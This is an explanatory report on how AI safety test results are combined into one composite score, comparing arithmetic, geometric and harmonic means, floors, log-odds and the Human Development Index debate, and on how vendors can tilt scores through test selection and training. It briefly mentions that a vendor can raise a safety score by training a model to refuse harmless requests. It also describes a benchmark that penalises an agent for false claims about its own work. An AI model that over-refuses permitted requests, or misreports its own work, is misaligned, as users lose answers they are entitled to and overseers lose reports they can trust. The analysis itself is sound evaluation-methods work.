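# Combining safety test results into one score, and how vendors can exploit the choice of tests

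## How safety test results become one score

A safety rating of an AI system is based on thousands of answers. A tester sends the system several kinds of prompts, such as requests for help with a crime or attempts to extract personal data, and counts how often it behaves safely on each kind. A formula then turns the counts into one number or grade. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), such results "drive leaderboards, release decisions, and marketing". The choice of formula matters because it determines how much a good result on one kind of prompt offsets a bad result on another. For example, a system can refuse almost every criminal request and still fall for most attempts to hijack it.

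A *category* is one kind of safety test, such as privacy, with its own set of prompts. A model's *safe rate* is the share of those prompts it handles safely, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The *failure rate* is one minus the safe rate, and researchers who test attacks call it the *attack success rate*. A *composite score* combines the results of several categories into one number. The *vendor* is the company whose model or product receives the score, and the *rating body* is whoever defines the composite and publishes the scores.

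Statisticians have built such composites for decades, mostly to compare countries. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced jointly with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It defines a composite indicator as a single index compiled from individual indicators on the basis of an underlying model. It cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 of them. The handbook sets out ten steps, from a theory of what the index should measure, through normalisation and weighting, to the presentation of the results. According to the handbook, building a composite depends more on the modeller's craft than on universally accepted scientific rules.

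### Two example models

Models A and B, both fictional, took the same three tests. In a prompt injection test, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model fails if it follows them.

| Category | Prompts | Model A: safe rate (safe responses) | Model B: safe rate (safe responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 0.98 (980) | 0.80 (800) |
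| Privacy | 200 | 0.90 (180) | 0.76 (152) |
| Prompt injection | 50 | 0.40 (20) | 0.70 (35) |

Each of the three categories has a weight of one third. The counts in brackets are calculated from the safe rates. Model A leads by 18 points on harmful requests and 14 on privacy, but trails by 30 on prompt injection. The tests also differ in size, so one more failure lowers a model's safe rate by 0.1 points on harmful requests but by 2 points on prompt injection.

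### From single responses to a published score

Before any testing, someone has to decide which categories of hazard to include. For AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the nonprofit industry association MLCommons, a working group chose them by consensus. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, list the 12 hazards it chose, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation and specialised advice on health or elections. Anyone could join the group, and staff of Google, Meta and Cohere were among those who wrote the paper. Employees of companies that make chat models therefore helped decide what counts as a hazard, which is not improper, since they know the systems well.

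The next step is to judge each response. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models, scoring the responses with each benchmark's prescribed judge. One benchmark uses a search for set phrases, another uses a classifier, and several use a language model. A phrase search could pass a response that opens with an apology and then gives harmful instructions. AILuminate uses a group of language models trained for the task, and people check a small percentage of the verdicts. The benchmark's designers normally choose the judge, but a vendor that tests its own model can choose the judge, the model version and the settings under which the model answers.

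When a tester puts the same item to a model in several ways, turning the verdicts into a rate requires choosing how to combine them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for assessing models under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, offers the mean, which averages every scored condition, and the worst case, which counts only the model's lowest score on each item. A model that usually behaves well but fails under one framing will score much higher under the mean.

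The rating body must then decide which direction counts as safe on each test. This is simple when studies report the same result in opposite ways. Model A's safe rate of 0.40 on prompt injection might appear in an attack study as a success rate of 0.60, and the rating body has to flip one of them before combining anything. The decision is harder for tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models with higher ability on such a test tended to have lower ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. The rating body has to decide whether willingness to answer harmless requests belongs in a safety score, and a vendor with a very cautious model has a reason to argue that it does not.

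*Normalisation* rescales the category results so that they can go into one formula. A common method is min-max, which subtracts the lowest score in the group of models from the model's own score, then divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies this method to a capability score. A model's result therefore depends on which other models are in the group. If a model scores 0.80 and the others range from 0.60 to 0.90, its normalised score is 0.67. If a model with a score of 0.20 joins the group, the same 0.80 becomes 0.86. The rating body picks the method and the comparison group, but a vendor with several models on the market can affect the group by choosing which ones to submit.

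A category's *stated weight* is its weight in the published formula. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives half the total weight to general capabilities and half to domain-specific ones, then divides each half equally among its benchmarks, so adding a benchmark to a group reduces the weight of the others in it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a plain average also gives extra weight to behaviours that several similar tests measure. Five of their eight benchmarks test the refusal of harmful requests. A rating body can also set weights unintentionally by pooling all the responses and taking one overall percentage. In the example of Models A and B, pooling would give harmful requests 80 per cent of the weight and prompt injection 4 per cent, because of the number of prompts in each category.

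Missing data also changes the weights. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, adds up three component scores with weights that sum to 1. If a component doesn't apply to a task, its weight drops to zero and the remaining weights determine the score. This is reasonable when the task determines which components apply, but it would be much less reasonable if a vendor could declare a category inapplicable.

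The rule for combining the categories determines whether a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another, which is called *compensation*. It also determines the *exchange rate*, which is how many points in one category offset the loss of one point in another. Most of the AI examples here use a weighted sum or a plain average, while the EU dashboard uses a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. The OECD handbook recommends that builders openly discuss whether to allow compensation at all.

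Finally, the rating body may turn the number into a rank or a grade. AILuminate's grades run from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that they are relative to a reference built from two open-weight models, the best performers on the benchmark among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons rates a system Poor if it produces more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, Fair if it produces more than one and a half times as many, and Good if it produces between half and one and a half times as many. If the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, any failure rate from 1 to 3 per cent earns a Good. A vendor at 3.1 per cent therefore has a strong incentive to cut its rate by a tenth of a point, but little to gain from cutting it further to 2 per cent. The grade also doesn't measure safety in absolute terms,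 as AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported at the launch.

### Why people want one number, and what it hides

Buyers want a single score to help them choose between models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, describes a developer who compares candidate models on one safety score. Many buyers are not specialists, and Peter Mattson, one of the chairs of the AILuminate project, told AIwire that the grades should be "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with". Regulators and standards bodies are also intended users. Vendors can easily advertise a grade, and MLCommons lets them state their top-level grade once it has published the official results.

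The OECD handbook describes a long-running disagreement over whether to combine indicators into a single figure. Supporters say that a summary figure can capture something real, and that it attracts the press and, through the press, policy makers. Opponents would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weights arbitrary. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but market prices supply its weights. No market prices a privacy leak against a prompt injection, so whoever builds a safety score has to choose the weights and justify them.

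The main objection to a single score is that it hides how a model did in each category. The handbook warns that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. For example, a reader who sees only Model A's composite cannot tell that the model fails on 30 of 50 injection prompts. This loss of detail matters because the evidence is against safety being one underlying trait that every category measures. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance in the models' abilities on the eight benchmarks and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77 per cent. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. They caution that the names only summarise statistical patterns and that the data cannot cleanly settle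 between two factors and three. One factor, however, is clearly too few. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also cites an earlier study of 12 models that found low agreement across four agent-safety benchmarks.

The usual remedy is to publish the breakdown beside the total score, as *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of risk management for AI agents, recommends. AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard as well as a top-level grade, and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* adds that nobody should rely on the benchmark alone. The breakdown helps readers who look at it but does less for a buyer who sees the top-level grade in an advertisement.

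### What current benchmarks do

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. In 166 of them (79 per cent), the main or only metric is a proportion based on two-way verdicts such as safe or unsafe. This discards a lot of information before anyone combines categories, because a mildly rude reply and a workable plan for an attack can each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. Almost all the benchmarks (94 per cent) acknowledge uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer, and they usually report a single figure without a confidence interval.

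Yu and colleagues criticise HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, for reporting a single attack success rate across very different kinds of harm. To show how much treating categories alike can matter, they take failure rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and multiply each by how often that kind of request appears in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 69 per cent of the test prompts on sexual content and 83 per cent of those on violence and extremism, so its failure rate was less than twice as high for sexual content. After the adjustment, the expected frequency of a harmful response was nearly fourteen times as high for sexual content.

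The authors say that WildChat is not a representative sample, and they offer the exercise as an illustration. It is a good argument against using equal weights by default, but I don't think it justifies weighting by frequency alone.

Requests about self-harm make up only 0.05 per cent of the WildChat conversations, so weighting by frequency would almost remove them from the score, no matter how serious a single failure might be. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a separate factor.

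### Three things a vendor can do

First, a vendor can choose which results to report. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a developer's report on a content safety model, gives two averages for one of its benchmarks, one over all the risk categories and one without the spam and flooding category. Printing both lets readers see how the omission changes the average. A vendor that printed only the more flattering one would mislead them, and Model A's vendor would have an evident motive to leave out prompt injection.

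A vendor can also try to influence the weights by sitting on the committee that sets them or by lobbying the rating body. If the formula leaves a weight open, as the EU dashboard does with the balance between safety and capability, the vendor can quote the score at the setting that suits it. The term *test selection* covers these tactics as well as the choice of categories, benchmarks and model versions. None of them changes how safe the model is.

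Training aimed at the tests changes the model itself. MLCommons openly provides for such training. *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes its 12,000 public practice prompts and the 12,000 private ones used for the official test. If a model learns from the practice prompts to handle dangerous requests in general, its users benefit and the higher score is deserved. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a vendor can also raise an aggregate safety score by training the model to refuse more requests of every kind. Users with harmless questions then get more refusals.

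## Weighted means and how far a strong category offsets a weak one

Whether Model A or Model B counts as safer depends on the formula that combines their three safe rates. A plain average puts A ahead, 0.760 to 0.753, while the geometric mean puts B ahead, 0.752 to 0.707. The formulas differ in how much A's good results on harmful requests and privacy offset its 0.40 on prompt injection.

### One family of means

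Both formulas belong to a family called *power means*. To calculate a power mean, raise each category score x to an exponent p, take the weighted average of the results, and then undo the exponent by raising that average to 1/p:

M = (w₁x₁^p + w₂x₂^p + w₃x₃^p)^(1/p)

The weights w sum to 1. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of the result. The formula is undefined at p = 0 because it divides by p. But when p is close to 0, x^p is approximately 1 + p ln x, so the formula approaches the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the scores and then exponentiates the result. As p falls towards minus infinity, the mean approaches the lowest score.

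The figures below use the example's safe rates and equal weights. The last column gives Model A's exchange rate, which is the number of points on harmful requests worth as much as one point on prompt injection.

| Mean | Exponent p | Model A | Model B | Exchange rate for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.760 | 0.753 | 1.00 |
| Geometric | 0 (limit) | 0.707 | 0.752 | 2.45 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.648 | 0.751 | 6.00 |
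| Minimum | −∞ (limit) | 0.40 | 0.70 | No number of points is enough |

A lower exponent gives a lower composite unless all the category scores are equal. B's rates lie between 0.70 and 0.80, so its first three composites are almost the same. A's rates are far apart, and its composite drops by 11 points between the arithmetic and the harmonic mean. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance of the scores divided by twice their average. This formula gives a gap of 0.043 for A, where the true gap is 0.053, and 0.001 for B.

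A leads by only two thirds of a point under the arithmetic mean, and that lead disappears when the exponent falls to about 0.86. A rating body that wanted slightly less compensation than the arithmetic mean allows would rank B first, so A's vendor has a good reason to defend the arithmetic mean.

### Exchange rates between categories

Under the arithmetic mean, one more point in a category raises the composite by the category's weight, here a third of a point, whatever the starting level. For the geometric mean G, it is easiest to begin with logarithms. The logarithm of G is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the category scores, so its derivative with respect to one score x is w/x. The derivative of ln G is also the derivative of G divided by G. Multiplying through by G gives

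marginal value of a category = w × G / x

For Model A, one more point on prompt injection adds about 0.59 points to the composite (a third of 0.707 divided by 0.40), and one more point on harmful requests adds 0.24. The exchange rate is the ratio of these two gains. Because the weights are equal and G cancels, it equals 0.98 divided by 0.40, or 2.45. For Model B it is 0.80 divided by 0.70, or 1.14. If the weights differ, the rate is also multiplied by the ratio of the weights. For other means in the family, the ratio of the scores is raised to the power 1 − p, so the harmonic mean (p = −1) gives Model A a rate of 2.45 squared, or about 6.

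These rates hold only for small changes, because a category with a high score has little room to rise. If A lost one point on prompt injection, it would need a safe rate of 1.005 on harmful requests to keep its geometric mean, which is impossible. Even perfect results on both harmful requests and privacy would raise A's geometric mean only to 0.737, still below B's, although they would raise its arithmetic mean to 0.80. A's vendor could overtake B more easily by improving the weak category, since five more safe responses to the 50 injection prompts would raise that rate to 0.50 and the geometric mean to 0.761.

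A stated weight also means different things under different formulas. With a weight of one third, the arithmetic mean counts a point the same in every category. The geometric mean counts proportional changes, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 has the same effect as a rise from 0.80 to 0.88. (The same formula gives different exchange rates for failure rates, as the next section explains.)

Under the geometric mean, weakness in one category also lowers the marginal value of the others, because G appears in the formula. If A's safe rate on prompt injection were 0.80 instead of 0.40, one more point on harmful requests would add 0.30 points to its composite instead of 0.24. Critics of the Human Development Index object to this dependence between categories.

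### Zeros and floors

A zero in any category makes the geometric mean zero, because the scores are multiplied together. In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, a critique of the United Nations' development indices, Anand (2018) gives the example of a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Raising the first score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. The harmonic mean has the same problem. It approaches zero as any score approaches zero, because the reciprocal of that score grows without limit.

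A common remedy is a *floor*, a small positive number that replaces any lower score. Suppose Model A had failed all 50 injection prompts. Its geometric mean would be 0.353 with a floor of 0.05, 0.207 with a floor of 0.01, and 0.096 with a floor of 0.001. A model that scored 0.30 in every category would lose to A under the first floor and beat it under the other two. Whoever sets the floor would therefore decide which model ranks higher, and they couldn't determine the right value from the test results.

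Anand calls such replacements a "fudge". He argues that if valid data make an index useless, the statistician should discard the index and keep the data. For example, the UN's Gender Inequality Index treats countries with no women in parliament as if women held 0.1 per cent of the seats, and Anand asks why the figure is not 0.01 or 0.001 per cent. He also reports the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the index falls as a score approaches zero, but jumps back up at zero because of the substitute value. Raising every score below a floor to that floor avoids the jump, but then a model that resists no attacks gets the same credit as one that resists a few. In a small test, a zero may also be bad luck, which the section on spread and sample size discusses.

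### Three benchmarks that limit compensation

HiveTrace publishes a leaderboard of guardrails, which are filters that screen content for a chatbot or other AI system. A guardrail can fail by blocking safe content (a false positive) or by letting harmful content through (a false negative). HiveTrace's *Methodology* combines the results in three steps:

1. The score for each dataset is the harmonic mean of the share of safe content passed and the share of harmful content caught.
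2. The score for each group of related datasets, such as jailbreak tests, is the harmonic mean of the dataset scores.
3. The final score is the geometric mean of the group scores.

The harmonic mean makes good sense in the first step because it gives zero to a guardrail that blocks everything, which catches all the harmful content but passes none of the safe content. An arithmetic mean would give it 0.5. HiveTrace's explanation of the later steps is less accurate. It says the weakest dataset defines the group score, but two datasets at 0.9 and 0.3 have a harmonic mean of 0.45, well above the weaker one. It also justifies using the geometric mean in the last step by saying that it penalises imbalance "more strongly". This is true relative to the arithmetic mean but not to the harmonic mean used in the first two steps, since the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.52.

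Because the steps use different means, the final score also depends on how HiveTrace groups the datasets. Suppose a guardrail scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on four datasets. Its final score is 0.52 if the weak dataset forms its own group and the other three form a second, but 0.64 if the datasets are split into two pairs. A vendor whose product is weak on one dataset would therefore prefer that dataset to be grouped with others. HiveTrace also cautions that it publishes neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals, so small differences in rank may mean nothing.

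The choice of mean does not always change the ranking. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ways of making reasoning models safer without making them refuse harmless questions in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*. Their summary figure is a harmonic mean, and the published values match one calculated from the safety rate, 100 minus the over-refusal rate, and the score on general reasoning tests. Recalculating it as a plain average leaves the six methods in the same order at all three model sizes. Most of the component scores lie between 70 and 99, and the two averages differ by at most about two and a half points. When models are about equally good at everything, a vendor has little to gain from arguing about the mean.

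Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed case for the geometric mean in *VAHBench*, a benchmark from outside safety that tests AI agents on making short drama series. They score each result on three dimensions of quality: whether the video meets the specification, is consistent from shot to shot, and is physically and audibly plausible. They reject the arithmetic mean because it lets one dimension offset another at a constant rate, and the minimum because improvements outside the worst dimension don't change the score. They compare scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335. On 180 real runs, the arithmetic mean was higher than the geometric mean by 0.063 on average.

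Zhang and colleagues use a floor of 0.05 and acknowledge that it makes all lower values indistinguishable. In one of their examples, a result that scores 0.8 on every measured dimension gets 64 points out of 100. If another dimension is then measured and scores zero, the floor keeps the total at 25.4 instead of zero.

They consider even the geometric mean too lenient for one requirement, completeness, because an agent that delivers a tenth of the requested footage has not done the job, however good that tenth is. They therefore multiply the rest of the score by completeness, so the total cannot exceed the completeness score, apart from the effect of the floor. With completeness at 0.1 and everything else at 0.8, the result is 8 points, compared with 28 under a geometric mean and 45 under an arithmetic mean. Multiplying by completeness had a large effect on the results. OpenAI's agent Codex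 had higher average quality than Anthropic's Claude Code (0.616 against 0.513) but much lower completeness (0.136 against 0.814), and it finished with 8.47 points to Claude Code's 47.86.

The part of VAHBench closest to safety lets a strong score do more to offset a weak one. Zhang and colleagues take the arithmetic mean of two components, one that checks whether the agent's claims about its own work are true and one that measures how many of its tasks succeeded. An agent that completes 80 per cent of its tasks but makes a demonstrably false claim about them gets 0.4, whereas a geometric mean would give it zero. They also report the honesty result separately, which is sensible because a reader could not detect the false claim from the combined figure.

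### The Human Development Index

Economists have argued at length about a switch from one mean to another in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. The index ranks countries by combining life expectancy, schooling and national income per head. UNDP first rescales each to between 0 and 1, using fixed lower and upper bounds. It takes the logarithm of income before rescaling, so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country than in a poor one.

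Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled figures. That year UNDP changed to the geometric mean, moved the bounds, and revised the measures of income and schooling. UNDP wrote in its report that under the new formula there was "no longer perfect substitutability across dimensions", and that poor performance in any dimension would now show directly in the index. Anand replied that poor performance had always shown in the old index.

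Martin Ravallion, then head of the World Bank's development research group, calculated the exchange rates. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2010) argued that the new formula had greatly reduced the weight of longevity in poor countries, and that most users would not notice. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) presented the figures to a wider audience. Ravallion asked how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year.

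In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, the index valued an extra year of life at $0.51 a year, less than 0.3 per cent of average income. A policy that raised annual incomes by 52 cents a head and shortened lives by a year would have counted as progress in human development. The value was $5.51 in Liberia, or 1.7 per cent of average income, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A year of life was worth over 17,000 times as much in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income was only 460 times as high. The switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in 161 of the 169 countries.

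#### The mean and the logarithm

Two features of the index contribute to these figures, and the formula makes it possible to separate them. Let Y be income per head and L life expectancy. Dividing the marginal value of a year of life by the marginal value of a dollar gives, for the geometric mean,

value of a year of life = Y × ln(Y / Y_min) / (L − L_min)

The lower bounds in 2010 were $163 for income and 20 years for life expectancy. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of about 47 years, so the formula gives 50 cents, which agrees with Ravallion's figure apart from rounding. For the arithmetic mean the same calculation gives

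value of a year of life = Y × ln(Y_max / Y_min) / (L_max − L_min)

With the 2010 upper bounds of $108,211 and 83.2 years, this is 10.3 per cent of income in every country, which would be about $18 in Zimbabwe and $8,300 in a country 460 times as rich.

The logarithm of income therefore accounts for the factor of 460 between the richest and poorest countries, and would do so under the old mean too. The geometric mean accounts for the rest of the 17,000-fold difference, a factor of about 37. Removing the logarithm would not be an obvious improvement, because with unlogged income and an arithmetic mean, a year of life would be worth about $1,700 everywhere, nearly ten times what the average Zimbabwean earned in a year.

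The part that comes from the mean is another case of the zero problem. Zimbabwe's income was just above the lower bound, so its rescaled income was only about 0.01. At that level, the geometric mean makes each extra dollar count about twelve times as much as the arithmetic mean does, and each extra year of life about a third as much. A lower bound of $100 would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe from 50 cents to about $3.70. Ravallion found that the new bounds alone did not cause the fall in the value of longevity, but he agreed that other bounds would have made the index less sensitive to the change of mean.

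#### The replies

Francisco Rodriguez replied for UNDP, and this report relies on Ravallion's account of his arguments in the rejoinder *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. According to Ravallion, Rodriguez argued that it was incorrect to calculate money values from the HDI at all, because its trade-offs were irrelevant. He also attributed the low values in poor countries to the declining weight of income, and he defended the new formula because it ended perfect substitution.

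Ravallion's answer to the first argument is convincing. Choosing a degree of substitution means choosing trade-offs, so UNDP could not change the formula because of substitution and then call the trade-offs irrelevant. Rodriguez was partly right on the second argument. The logarithm explains much of the gap between rich and poor countries, but it does not explain the drop in 2010, because UNDP had used logged income before. Ravallion accepted the third argument as a criticism of the old index but denied that it justified the new one. He preferred an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which gives each component diminishing returns and then adds them up, so one component's contribution does not depend on the level of the others.

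Zambrano, in *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, defended the new index by comparing its rankings with those of the alternatives Ravallion had proposed. The rankings largely agreed, and where they differed, he judged the 2010 index closer to Sen's idea of human development, which concerns what people are able to do and be. Two indices can rank countries alike and still reward quite different policies, so this agreement is less relevant to a government that wants to raise its score than to someone who only reads the rankings.

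Anand's main objection is to the mean alone, since he measures the value of a year of life in HDI points, not dollars. An extra year added the same number of points in every country under the old index, but under the new one it adds more where people are richer and better educated. Anand thinks this conflicts with the principle that everyone has an equal claim to life. He cites a later calculation by Ravallion that, with income and schooling unchanged, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the score of the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. Anand recommends returning to the arithmetic mean.

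Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, defends the geometric mean against Anand. He argues that most people would rather spend an extra year of life in comfort than in poverty, so a year lived in comfort can reasonably add more to a measure of how well a country is doing. This doesn't mean that saving lives in poor countries matters less, because how much priority to give them is decided separately, when someone combines the country scores into a judgement about the world. Most people would then give extra weight to the worst off. Fleurbaey thinks readers mistake a low marginal value for a low priority because UNDP publishes the country scores without taking this second step.

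His argument depends on the same people enjoying the components together. Income is of little use to someone who dies young, and a long life is worth less if it is miserable. Whether the same holds for safety tests depends on the system. If an attacker can hijack an email assistant and make it forward private messages, its good results on ordinary privacy prompts overstate how well it protects its users, so it is reasonable for a formula to discount them. But a model's refusal to help with a burglary protects the householder equally well whether or not the model also falls for prompt injections. When harms are separate like this, they add up, and a weighted sum describes them better.

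Fleurbaey also thinks Anand exaggerates the zero problem. He shows that when the other two components are at 0.5, the marginal value of the third stays below 3 until that component drops under 0.02. In the old index, the marginal value was always one third. But Zimbabwe, the case that started the dispute, had a rescaled income of 0.01, which is outside the range Fleurbaey finds unworrying.

His advice on where to put the zero is more useful. He argues that zero in a geometric mean should stand for a level so bad that nothing else matters, and he doubts that a complete lack of formal schooling qualifies, since illiterate people can lead rich lives. The designer of a safety score would have to ask the same question about each category. Failing every prompt injection test might well disqualify an agent that reads its owner's email and can send money, but it would hardly disqualify a chatbot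 that sees only what its user types.

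## Categories with different base rates

Model A's safe rate is 0.98 on harmful requests and 0.40 on prompt injection, and real models show gaps just as wide. A category's *base rate* is the typical safe or failure rate in that category across a group of models. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, measured base rates in ten categories by sending 250 prompts to 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. He works for Aymara, which makes the software that wrote the prompts from a short policy for each category and judged whether the responses complied. Contreras dropped 24 prompts because the software's verdicts on them were inconsistent, which left 20 to 25 in each category. A human reviewer checked 226 responses and agreed with the software on 93 per cent of them.

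| Category | Average safe rate (%) | Lowest model (%) | Highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3 | 100.0 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0 | 100.0 |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2 | 100.0 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0 | 100.0 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0 | 100.0 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3 | 100.0 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5 | 95.7 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7 | 100.0 |
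| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1 | 45.5 |

The best model on privacy and impersonation scored lower than the worst model in any of the top five categories. Differences between categories account for about 64 per cent of the variation among the 200 scores, and differences between models for about 15 per cent (calculated from Contreras's analysis of variance).

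The base rate depends on the tester's policy and prompts as well as on the models, so a low rate does not always mean that the models are dangerous. The policy on privacy and impersonation forbids writing anything in the name of a real person without consent, but Contreras suggests that developers may see imitating a public figure as creative or satirical. For sexually explicit content, he told the software to write more challenging prompts.

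Differences in base rates also affect the composite. A model with the average rate in every category would have an arithmetic mean of 0.732 and a geometric mean of 0.689. One more point on privacy and impersonation would add 3.9 times as much to its geometric mean as one more point on misinformation, although both categories have the same stated weight. This extra influence is sensible if privacy and impersonation rates are low because models expose people to harm, but much harder to defend if they are low because the tester wrote a stricter policy than most vendors accept.

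### Gains near the ceiling

In a category with a high base rate, many models score at or near the maximum, so their scores no longer distinguish them (a *ceiling effect*). Twelve of the 20 models Contreras tested had perfect scores on misinformation, but that category had only 22 prompts, so a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 13 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

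The geometric mean of safe rates adds a second problem, because it rises very little when a vendor removes the last failures in a category. Suppose Model A's vendor raises its safe rate on harmful requests from 0.98 to 0.998. The model now gives 2 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts instead of 20, but its composite rises by only 0.6 per cent. One more safe response on the 50 prompt injection tests would raise that category's safe rate from 0.40 to 0.42 and the composite by 1.6 per cent. A vendor that wanted a better score would therefore work on prompt injection instead of harmful requests.

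The geometric mean of safe rates rewards an improvement from 0.40 to 0.41 more than one from 0.98 to 0.998. Whether this is the right priority depends partly on how many attempts people can make. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 harmful requests would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful response at a safe rate of 0.98, but only an 18 per cent chance at 0.998. An attacker who made three attempts at prompt injection would have a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once at a safe rate of 0.40, and a 93 per cent chance at 0.41. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. Even so, the improvement from 0.98 to 0.998 could protect people much more than the one from 0.40 to 0.41.

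### Safe rates or failure rates

Researchers who test attacks usually report failure rates, so a rating body might average those instead of safe rates. This doesn't change the ranking under the arithmetic mean, because the average failure rate is one minus the average safe rate, but it reverses the ranking of Models A and B under the geometric mean. The table also shows the average log-odds, which the next part explains. As before, the exchange rate is the number of points on harmful requests that changes the average as much as one point on prompt injection.

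| Composite | Model A | Model B | Safer model | Exchange rate for Model A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of safe rates | 0.760 | 0.753 | A | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of safe rates | 0.707 | 0.752 | B | 2.45 |
| Geometric mean of failure rates (lower is better) | 0.106 | 0.243 | A | 0.03 |
| Average log-odds of a safe response | 1.89 | 1.13 | A | 0.08 |

The geometric mean compares models by the ratios between their rates, and those ratios change when failure rates replace safe rates. On harmful requests, A's safe rate is 1.2 times B's, but B's failure rate is ten times A's (0.20 against 0.02). On privacy, A's advantage rises from 1.2 times to 2.4 times. On prompt injection, B's advantage changes little, from 1.75 times to 2 times. A's two advantages multiply to 1.45 for safe rates, less than B's 1.75, but to 24 for failure rates, far more than B's 2.

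The reversal also changes how the geometric mean treats uneven results. It lowers the composite of a model with uneven rates, which penalizes the model if they are safe rates but rewards it if they are failure rates. A's failure rates have a plain average of 0.240 and a geometric mean of 0.106. A rating body that adopted the geometric mean to limit compensation, but entered failure rates, would allow more compensation than a plain average does.

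If Model A failed all 50 injection prompts, its geometric mean of failure rates would be 0.126, still about half of Model B's. A model with no failures in one category gets a composite of zero, the best possible score, however badly it does elsewhere. All 12 of Contreras's models with no failures in at least one category would tie for first, including the one that came second from bottom with an average safe rate of 59.5 per cent. Leaderboards that combine attack success rates should therefore convert them to safe rates before taking a geometric mean.

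### Log-odds

One way to avoid choosing between safe and failure rates is to average log-odds. The odds of a safe response are the safe rate divided by the failure rate, so a safe rate of 0.98 gives odds of 49 to 1. The *log-odds* is the natural logarithm of the odds, here 3.89. Swapping the two rates turns the odds into 1/49 and the log-odds into −3.89. Every model's average changes sign, and the models' safety ranking stays the same.

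For Models A and B, this neutral measure puts A ahead. The reason is visible when the average is rewritten in terms of the two geometric means:

average log-odds = ln (geometric mean of safe rates / geometric mean of failure rates)

B's geometric mean of safe rates is 6 per cent higher than A's, but its geometric mean of failure rates is 2.3 times as high, so the difference in failure rates puts A ahead. Model A would stay ahead even if it handled only 4 of the 50 injection prompts safely. Log-odds give the same ranking whether the inputs are safe rates or failure rates, but they let a near-perfect result in one category make up for very weak results in others. A rating body that wants to prevent strong categories from offsetting weak ones should not use log-odds for the composite.

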